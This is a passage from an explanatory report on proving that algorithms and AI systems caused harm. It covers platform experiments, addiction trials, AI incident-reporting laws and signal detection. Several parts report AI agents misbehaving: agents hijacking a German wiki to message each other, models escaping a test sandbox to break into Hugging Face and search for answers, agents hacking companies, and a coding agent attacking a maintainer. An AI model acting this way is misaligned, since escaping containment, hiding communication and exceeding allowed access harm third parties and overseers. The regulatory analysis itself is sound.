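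On average, relying on the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than real users chose. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan material. When an account switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the home page changed more slowly.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not the main reason for partisan viewing after the company changed its algorithm in 2019. It can't show whether the recommendations also shaped the preferences of the people whose histories the accounts replayed. The accounts also have no feelings or attitudes to measure. The study concerned politics, and a similar audit might find that a 13-year-old with an eating disorder gets far more harmful recommendations, but researchers would need other evidence to show what the videos did to her.

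### What happens when people leave a platform

Most research on mental health has tested whole platforms rather than algorithms. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to stop using Facebook for four weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election. Some users stopped using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a comparison group stopped for only one week. The researchers published the effects on users' emotional state in 2025.

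Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this gradual rollout to compare students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not. All these researchers measured effects in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how much people normally differ from each other.

| Study | What changed | Average effect on well-being or mental health |
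|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | Four weeks without Facebook | 0.09 better |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 19,857 Facebook users | Six weeks without Facebook instead of one | 0.060 better |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 15,585 Instagram users | Six weeks without Instagram instead of one | 0.041 better |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook's arrival at a college | 0.085 worse |

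An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. That is small, but an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If one user in 50 improved by three standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would also be 0.06. The average alone is not enough to distinguish that case from one in which everyone felt slightly better, and it is even less informative about a particular user.

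The college study also makes it harder to blame algorithms, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, after most of the expansion that Braghieri and colleagues studied. They concluded that the harm came mainly from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others. If so, a social network can harm people's mental health without a ranked feed, although a ranked feed might make the harm worse.

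Experiments that remove one person at a time from an app also can't measure what would happen if nobody had it. A student who leaves Instagram while her friends stay on it may feel left out. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave an app for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But if most other students at their college left too, they would pay an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram.

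### The argument over teenagers

Few of these experiments included anyone under 18, so much of the argument about teenagers depends on surveys. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed answers from 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (2022) objected that this analysis combined social media with television and computer use, and boys with girls. When they looked only at social media use among girls, the link with well-being was considerably stronger.

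Neither result rules out confounding, since depressed teenagers may use social media more. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and found that it did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The committee did not rule out serious harm to some adolescents, and it described several ways such harm could occur.

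Researchers also disagree about how to combine the experiments. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 of them and found an average effect so small that it could have been zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch replied that many of these experiments lasted only a few days, when people may feel worse because they miss the app. They argued that the longer experiments do show a benefit. The objection is reasonable, but the larger and longer studies in the table still found small average effects.

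Companies may hold better evidence than they have published. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, Meta ran an experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said the method was flawed because participants may have expected to feel better. The same objection applies to the academic experiments, since people always know when they have left a platform.

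The evidence suggests that leaving social media helps the average adult a little and that some teenagers may suffer much more from using it, but nobody seems to have measured yet how much of this comes from ranking. That would be a weak basis for blaming one algorithm for one person's illness, though the Los Angeles jury had to answer a different question.

### The Los Angeles trial

The claimant was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M., or Kaley. She began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that she became addicted to both and that the addiction contributed to depression, anxiety and other problems. She sued Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her case was a *bellwether*, which a court tries early to show both sides how similar claims might fare. More than 3,300 such claims were pending in California's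 state courts by June 2026, and about 2,400 more in a federal court there, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains that Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and *infinite scroll*, a feed that never ends. They argued that the companies had built these features to keep children using the apps for as long as possible, and did not ask the jury to find that any particular video or post had hurt Kaley.

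The two sides disagreed about whether this had made her ill. Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction, testified for Kaley and compared social media to a drug. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from what he called problematic use. Meta's lawyers pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube was a video service rather than social media, and that Kaley had watched its short videos, which play in an endless feed, for only about a minute a day on average.

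These arguments were about both general and specific causation. Lembke could explain how an app might become addictive, but that did not establish that an app had made Kaley ill. Kaley's medical history could show that she had other troubles, but not that she would have been just as ill without the apps. Under California law, the jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, even if it was not the only factor.

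The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). On 25 March they found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They also found that each company knew its platform could be dangerous for minors and had failed to warn of this adequately (Education Week, 2026).

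The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, so it added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta's share of the $6 million total was 70 per cent, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

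### Why the jury didn't need to identify a model

If Kaley had instead blamed the ranking models, her lawyers would have had to find out which versions ran over more than a decade, what each one showed her, and what a better version would have shown her. They would also have had to explain why Meta should pay for the effect of other people's posts.

A claim about design avoids most of that work. Infinite scroll can stay the same while a company retrains the model behind it every day. The jury therefore didn't need to know what was in the feed on a given day to decide whether the company should have given children a feed that ended, and whether the endless feed had contributed to Kaley's illness. The source at issue was the whole product, and neither company could deny operating its own.

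Judge Carolyn Kuhl relied on this distinction on 9 June, when she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices, and noted that the jury had been repeatedly instructed not to consider content. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She made a similar finding about YouTube.

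The design claim still depended on proof about one person. Judge Kuhl's ruling means that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence, whether or not she would have. It doesn't establish that Instagram or YouTube harms the average teenager.

The verdict is less useful to engineers than an experiment would be, because the jurors considered the design or operation of each platform as a whole. Their answers don't show how much harm came from autoplay, infinite scroll or notifications. Guess and colleagues isolated one feature, the ranked feed, and found that people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram without it. This supports the claim that design affects use, but nobody ran a comparable test of whether Kaley would have stayed well with a feed that ends.

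### The companies' reply

Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube filed on 13 July. Both companies argue that Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bar the claim. A Meta spokesperson said, as the company had after the verdict, that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

On the law, the companies argue that design and content can't be separated as the jury was told to separate them. They say an endless feed of blank pages would hold nobody's attention. If Kaley kept scrolling because she liked what she saw, and felt worse because she compared her body and life with those in the posts, then other people's posts contributed to both the addiction and the harm. The companies also regard choosing and arranging posts as a form of publishing, like an editor's choice of what to put on a front page.

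This objection has some merit, because the college study suggests that comparison with other people matters, and comparison requires content. But it doesn't show that design is harmless. Customers go to a casino for the games, but a casino that removed the clocks and locked the exits could still be responsible for how long they stayed. It is harder to measure how much harm the design added, and the two companies are right that a jury told to ignore content has no obvious way to do so.

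Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed a mother to sue over the death of her 10-year-old daughter, who had tried a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's algorithm recommended. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. Meta and YouTube could still win on appeal if the California courts interpret Section 230's protection more broadly. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, gives little weight to the early trials until the appeals courts have ruled, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026).

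### A claimant who barely used the apps

The next test case shows that a design claim can still depend heavily on one person's history. R.K.C., a minor from Florida, settled confidentially with Google, TikTok and Snap, leaving Meta as the only defendant. On 22 July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claim against Meta and received nothing from it.

Meta had argued that the plaintiff opened his accounts about six months before he sued. According to its figures, he spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 minutes on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a technology lawyer who was not speaking for either side, told the Daily Journal that it is much harder to blame infinite scroll for the problems of someone who scrolls for a few minutes. Such a claimant could try to show that he saw something especially harmful in that time, but the case would then be about content, and Section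 230 may protect the platform from liability for that.

The settlements with the other companies may have influenced the decision too, so the dismissal doesn't prove that his claim was weak. Kuhl scheduled trials for three more claimants starting on 28 October, with others to follow in 2027. More verdicts would show more clearly which claimants' histories persuade juries, although lawyers on both sides try to choose favourable cases and settle the rest.

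### When recommendations are too remote from the harm

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), three years before Kaley's verdict, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a claim about recommendation algorithms. A gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on 1 January 2017, and Islamic State (ISIS) claimed responsibility. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial help. The family argued that the companies' algorithms helped ISIS recruit and raise money by recommending ISIS material to people likely to be interested in it.

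The Court unanimously found the connection between the companies and the attack too distant for liability. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies had treated its posts differently from anyone else's. On the facts alleged, the algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content". If providing them to everyone were enough to create liability, the companies could be liable for every ISIS attack anywhere in the world.

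Two differences help explain why Kaley could win where Alassaf's family lost. The terrorism law required the companies to have knowingly assisted a wrongful act, whereas Kaley had to prove only negligence for compensation. She had also used the products herself, so there was no chain of recruiters, donors and a gunman between the feed and her injury. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, a companion to the Alassaf case, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendations.

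### The Molly Russell inquest

A British coroner linked recommendations to one child's death by examining the content itself. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017. About 2,100 of the 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Pinterest, an app for collecting pictures, also sent her emails recommending images about depression.

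The coroner, Andrew Walker, found in September 2022 that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of such material, some of which Molly had not asked for. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

Meta's representative had told the inquest that many of the posts were safe for children because they let people express their feelings. Walker viewed the material and disagreed. He could reach his conclusion without comparing Molly with other teenagers, but he could not test what she would have done with a different feed. Her account data showed what she saw but, like the transcripts in the chatbot cases, could not settle that question.

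An inquest in England establishes how someone died but can't decide who is legally liable. Walker therefore did not have to divide the blame among Instagram, Pinterest, the people who wrote the posts and Molly's illness. He sent the companies and the British government a report that raised concerns about age checks, recommendation algorithms and the lack of separate services for children and adults. He could raise these concerns without identifying the model that had selected each picture.

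### Claims by states

American states have also avoided having to prove what happened to each child. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after investigators posed as children on its platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. In March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, the jurors considered whether specific statements by Meta's executives had misled users about safety. They could decide that without tracing a particular child's injury to Meta's feed.

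In a second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered the effect on the community as a whole. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution. In August he fined the company another $567 million and ordered changes that included warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal. (A much larger award to New Mexico in October came from a separate case about Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports.)

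Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he thought restricting features its competitors could keep would harm Meta. Such restrictions might also do little to prevent harm, because teenagers might move to another app with the same features. The comparison with pollution let him assess the harm without naming the children affected, but an order against one company could not remove the harm's likely causes from the whole market.

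The largest federal case, brought against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, ended without a ruling. The trial began in Oakland in August, with an advisory jury and a judge who was to make the final decision. Tech Policy Press' *Four states take Meta to trial in California* describes the claims as alleging breaches of state consumer protection laws and of a federal law on children's data. In the same federal litigation, Meta and other companies had already settled a test case brought by a Kentucky school district, one of about 1,200 similar claims, according to Fortune (2026).

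On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle with 47 states, subject to court approval. It also promised daily time limits for children, fewer notifications and tighter controls on harmful material, according to Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement also lets users choose a feed without personalised recommendations, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026).

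The agreement deals with the problem of competitors more directly than Biedscheid's order did. Meta will release about 30 per cent of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount. Neither company had agreed to this when the states announced the settlement.

This settlement could lead to better evidence about causation, although a settlement itself proves nothing either way. An independent auditor will have extensive access to Meta's information and assess how well the new features work. If Meta introduced the time limits or the non-personalised feed to randomly chosen groups of teenagers first, the auditor could compare their sleep and mental health with those of teenagers still waiting for the change. That comparison will no longer be possible once every teenager has the new features.

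## Do incident reporting laws depend on a proven cause?

The main incident reporting laws do not require proof that a company's AI caused a harm before the company has to report it. In the EU a reasonable likelihood is enough, and in New York a reasonable belief. The laws aim to get information to regulators within days, before anyone sues. But each law covers only certain companies and certain harms, so a company may have no clear duty to report even when everyone knows which model was involved. If nobody knows who ran the model, there may be no company to make the report.

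Most of these laws are new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Europe's rule for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. The provider is usually the developer. It must report a *serious incident*, which is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

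- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident. After a death the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. For infrastructure failures and for violations that affect people in several countries, the limit is two days. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider can't delay it because an investigation is unfinished.

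The provider must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule could prevent some cases in which a company replaces a model before anyone has examined it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains "causal" with a version of the but-for test. An incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. For the job applicant whom five employers rejected, this wording makes each rejection a separate harm, so it makes no difference that the other four employers would have turned her down anyway.

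A harm can still be linked to an AI system when a human decision comes between them. The guidance gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a scan and chooses the wrong treatment. However, it excludes harms that result from unexpected uses or errors by the people operating the system.

The draft is unclear about how likely the link has to be. It uses "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as if they meant the same thing. A 23 per cent chance that a system caused an illness, as in the chatbot example, might count as "reasonably likely" but not as "more probable".

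Under the guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. An employer could therefore have to report a harmful screening system even if it couldn't reach the company that made it.

The European Commission published this guidance as a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the date the final version should start to apply, but the Commission does not appear to have issued it.

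The duty will probably have no practical effect for another year. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some of them, 2 August 2028. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems. Lawyers could still argue that the article already applies, because a widely used online copy gives 2 August 2026 as its start date.

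### Europe's rule for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, already have a separate duty to report. Article 55 requires them to send "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

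A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed rules, under which companies report on suspicion and explain the cause later. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company that signs the code must report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or if it reasonably suspects this. For serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, the limit is 15 days. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases. They send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

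In the first cases under this rule, the company was known but the harm was not, which is the opposite of the problem with anonymous deepfakes. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a disused German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that nobody had shown any measurable harm, so none of the code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not say when. Outside researchers had discovered the activity, which OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had both missed.

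OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four types:

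1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one in which the model could "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
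3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a developer will have 72 hours to report after deciding that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, and the law doesn't specify how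 sure the developer must be. New York's wording makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off a conclusion.

An incident in July 2026 showed that certainty about the source can matter little under these laws. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, one of them unreleased. During a test of their hacking abilities, the models had escaped from an isolated environment and searched for the test's answers.

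Although OpenAI knew which models were responsible and what they had done, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was arguably not required to report the attack under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which has the same definition. The first three types of incident require actual injury or enormous damage. The fourth might apply, but it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, and it is even harder to show that the attack demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

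European law may have been clearer in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the AI Act, although future ones may not be. Article 55 may leave a gap, according to The Next Web, because it applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was for internal research. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

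A California report would also be of limited use for tracing an incident to a specific model. It must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to give the exact model version or explain the cause. The public can't get the reports through records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies.

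### The OECD's voluntary framework

The OECD has published a framework for reporting AI incidents that it hopes governments and companies everywhere will use. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it covers any event in which "one or more AI systems" directly or indirectly lead to harm, even if the harm isn't serious.

The OECD's voluntary reporting form lets the person filing it mark AI as a contributing factor, which is a weaker claim than saying that the harm would not have happened without AI. The filer can therefore give an answer like the one the medical experts gave about heroin in the *Burrage* case, or report an incident in which several systems played a part.

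### Who would report an anonymous chatbot?

Suppose somebody downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to remove its safeguards and offers it on an anonymous website as a companion chatbot. The chatbot persuades a woman in Dublin to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and a seizure leaves her with a serious head injury. The website disappears. Her sister has screenshots of the conversations, and the chatbot's writing resembles that of a well-known model from a large American company.

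We assume that the company is a frontier developer, has signed the European code and operates in both California and New York, so that the rules are as likely as possible to apply.

| Rule | Who would have to report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Probably nobody | A companion chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the provider would be the unknown operator |
| EU, general-purpose models | Possibly the original developer | It must report serious harm that it reasonably suspects its model caused |
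| California | Probably nobody | The operator is not a frontier developer, and the injury fits none of the four types well |
| New York, from January 2027 | Probably nobody | The definition is the same as California's |
| OECD framework | Nobody | Reporting is voluntary, though the sister could do it |

The European duty on general-purpose models comes closest to covering this case. But the developer would first have to hear about the injury, perhaps from a news article, and then suspect that its model caused it. The screenshots might suggest a family of models, but other companies may have built models on the same parameters or imitated their style. The developer could also argue that the altered copy is no longer its model.

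Under California's law, someone might argue that removing the safeguards was an unauthorised modification that resulted in bodily injury, especially if the model's licence forbade it. That argument would be weak for parameters that the company had published for anyone to alter. New York's governor addressed altered models in a memo when she signed the RAISE Act. The memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), refers to "an incident report, if any" about a modified frontier model, which suggests that such reports are possible but not always necessary.

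Lowering the standard of causation would not change most of these answers. The sister can already show a likely link between the chatbot's advice and the injury, but there is no company that can recognise the model as its own and has a duty to report the injury.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested how well a set of reporting criteria would work on real incidents. They designed a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on rules from public health, finance and other fields. It has eight criteria:

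1. Was AI a cause, and how confident can we be?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its parameters, or did its developer lose control? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and was it at least "severe", the fourth of five levels?
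6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems?

The researchers then worked through ten incidents and decided whether each should lead to escalation, a less urgent alert or no international response.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised images made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
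| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an AI coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework did not require anyone to identify the model. The coding agent incident produced an alert because AI was clearly involved, even though nobody knew who operated the agent or which model it used. The ricin case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that the suspects used AI. In the shooting case, AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not contribute to it.

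The framework worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as the espionage. The Grok images and the psychological harm were much harder to assess. A single image or conversation would not have been severe enough to escalate, and both incidents escalated only because the fourth criterion allowed the researchers to assess many cases together.

California's law has no comparable provision, since its catastrophic harms must arise from "a single incident". The EU's AI Act recognises that risks can spread widely but has no working method for adding up small incidents. By contrast, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial companies to combine computer failures that share a root cause. It also sets measurable thresholds, such as whether a failure affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours.

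Adding cases together still doesn't work for continuing, low-level harm, which OpenAI's figures on psychosis may reflect. If such a harm is always present in many countries, it always meets the criteria for cross-border harm. The regulator would then receive either constant alerts, which it would learn to ignore, or none.

These results are better evidence of where reporting rules fail than of how well the new framework works. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the outcomes, without an independent list of correct answers. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. They also compared their framework with the wording of existing laws, rather than asking regulators to apply those laws to the ten cases.

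Their account of the two hardest cases is also not fully consistent. They report that both cases were escalated for severity, which requires a score of at least four. But when they used the scale's numerical descriptions, neither case reached four in any category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining those scores, so a stricter assessor might not have escalated either case.

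### Reporting a change in the rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, which they borrow from finance. A bank expects to lose some money to fraud every month. It tracks the normal level and escalates when losses exceed an agreed limit, without waiting to learn who committed each fraud. An AI company could do the same in three steps:

1. Companies and regulators agree on definitions of harm, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet share.
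2. Each company measures the rate continuously, rather than publishing an occasional study.
3. They set a tolerance, and the company must report when the rate goes beyond it or keeps rising for a set period.

For example, suppose 7 in every 10,000 of a chatbot's weekly users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, and the agreed limit is 9. After an update, the rate rises to 10. With 800 million users, that is an extra 240,000 people a week. The company must report the rise, although it can't say which users the update affected or whether the update caused the rise. The regulator can then ask what changed that week.

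The rise might have an innocent explanation, such as a more sensitive detector or a new group of users. A more serious weakness is that the method can treat existing harm as normal. If a chatbot has made people ill at a steady rate since its launch, the company never has to report it. Gomez and colleagues partly deal with this by suggesting fixed limits for particular harms. But someone would have to choose those limits, and companies currently hold nearly all of the data, so each company will in effect set its own baselines unless regulators do.

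Tolerance-based monitoring suits large commercial services, where the company can measure a harm across millions of users but can't trace it in any one of them. It would do nothing about the anonymous companion chatbot, whose operator would not be counting harms.

### How much evidence should a report require?

The main argument for a causal threshold is that it limits regulators' workload. The European Commission's draft guidance says that limiting reports to serious incidents filters out those the authorities don't need to act on. If each of the roughly 560,000 ChatGPT users a week who show possible signs of psychosis or mania required a report, regulators would receive about 80,000 reports a day from one product, many of them about people who would have been ill anyway. Sidhu and colleagues warn that even companies' own staff may struggle with the number of alerts from automated monitoring.

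A company can also suffer unfairly if people treat a report as proof of guilt. Regulators can reduce this risk without raising the threshold. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports.

The best argument against a high threshold is that the evidence is usually split between parties that each see only part of it. A developer may see a model give dangerous advice but never learn what the user did next. A hospital may treat the injury without knowing that a chatbot was involved. Gomez and colleagues call this *detection asymmetry*. If each has to establish the cause before reporting, neither will report, and nobody will connect the advice to the injury. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about the American laws, which require companies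 to settle questions that a report should help to answer. A strict threshold also gives companies a reason not to investigate, because they would have to report only the links they establish.

Medicine uses a lower standard. In British drug trials, a harmful response counts as a suspected reaction to the drug if there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it, meaning that some facts or arguments suggest a causal link, according to *Clinical trials for medicines*. But a trial records which drug each patient received, so someone can check after a serious reaction even if the researchers didn't know at the time. With AI, there is often no equivalent record of which model was used.

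A low threshold for causation is manageable if the first report is short and the harm has to be serious. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice at first and a fuller account once the company has dealt with the incident, with periodic summaries for less urgent events. The EU's rules already allow an incomplete first report. A short first report would take companies little effort, and regulators could discard false alarms later.

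Even a well-designed reporting duty will miss incidents that companies don't notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may choose whether to review those from the public.

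## How can a pattern of harm be detected without tracing each case?

Many reports that an AI product harmed someone can together reveal a hazard, even if nobody has established the cause of any one case. Drug regulators have relied on this idea for decades. A single report rarely proves anything, because a patient who has a stroke a month after starting a new medicine might have had it anyway. But if strokes make up an unusually large share of the reports about that medicine, the regulator has a reason to investigate.

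### An excess of one kind of report

Doctors, patients and manufacturers send reports of suspected side effects to large databases, and software compares the reports about each medicine with those about all the others. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR):

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

To see how this could work for AI, imagine a regulator that collects reports of harm from every kind of AI product. It wants to know whether companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, are linked to self-harm. The four letters are counts of reports, and the numbers here are invented:

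| Product | Reports of self-harm | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| All other AI products | c = 300 | d = 9,700 | 10,000 |

Self-harm makes up 15 per cent of reports about companion apps and 3 per cent of reports about other products, so the ratio is 5.

The calculation doesn't need the number of users, which regulators often don't know. The ratio also doesn't change if people who use companion apps complain more about everything. If they sent twice as many reports of every kind, *a* and *b* would both double and the ratio would still be 5.

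The ratio could be high by chance, especially when reports are few. Its 95 per cent confidence interval here runs from 3.5 to 7.1. With only 20 reports about companion apps, three of them about self-harm, the ratio would also be 5, but the interval would run from about 1.8 to 14. That would still count as a signal under the criteria in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, an interval entirely above 1 and a value of at least 4 on a standard test of chance (chi-squared).

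A regulator that checks many products will also find signals where there is no hazard. With 100 types of product and 50 types of harm, it must calculate 5,000 ratios, and about 125 of their intervals could lie above 1 by chance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that low thresholds produce too many false signals to investigate, while high ones delay the discovery of real side effects. It recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a real side effect may raise the risk only slightly.

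### Why a high ratio can mislead

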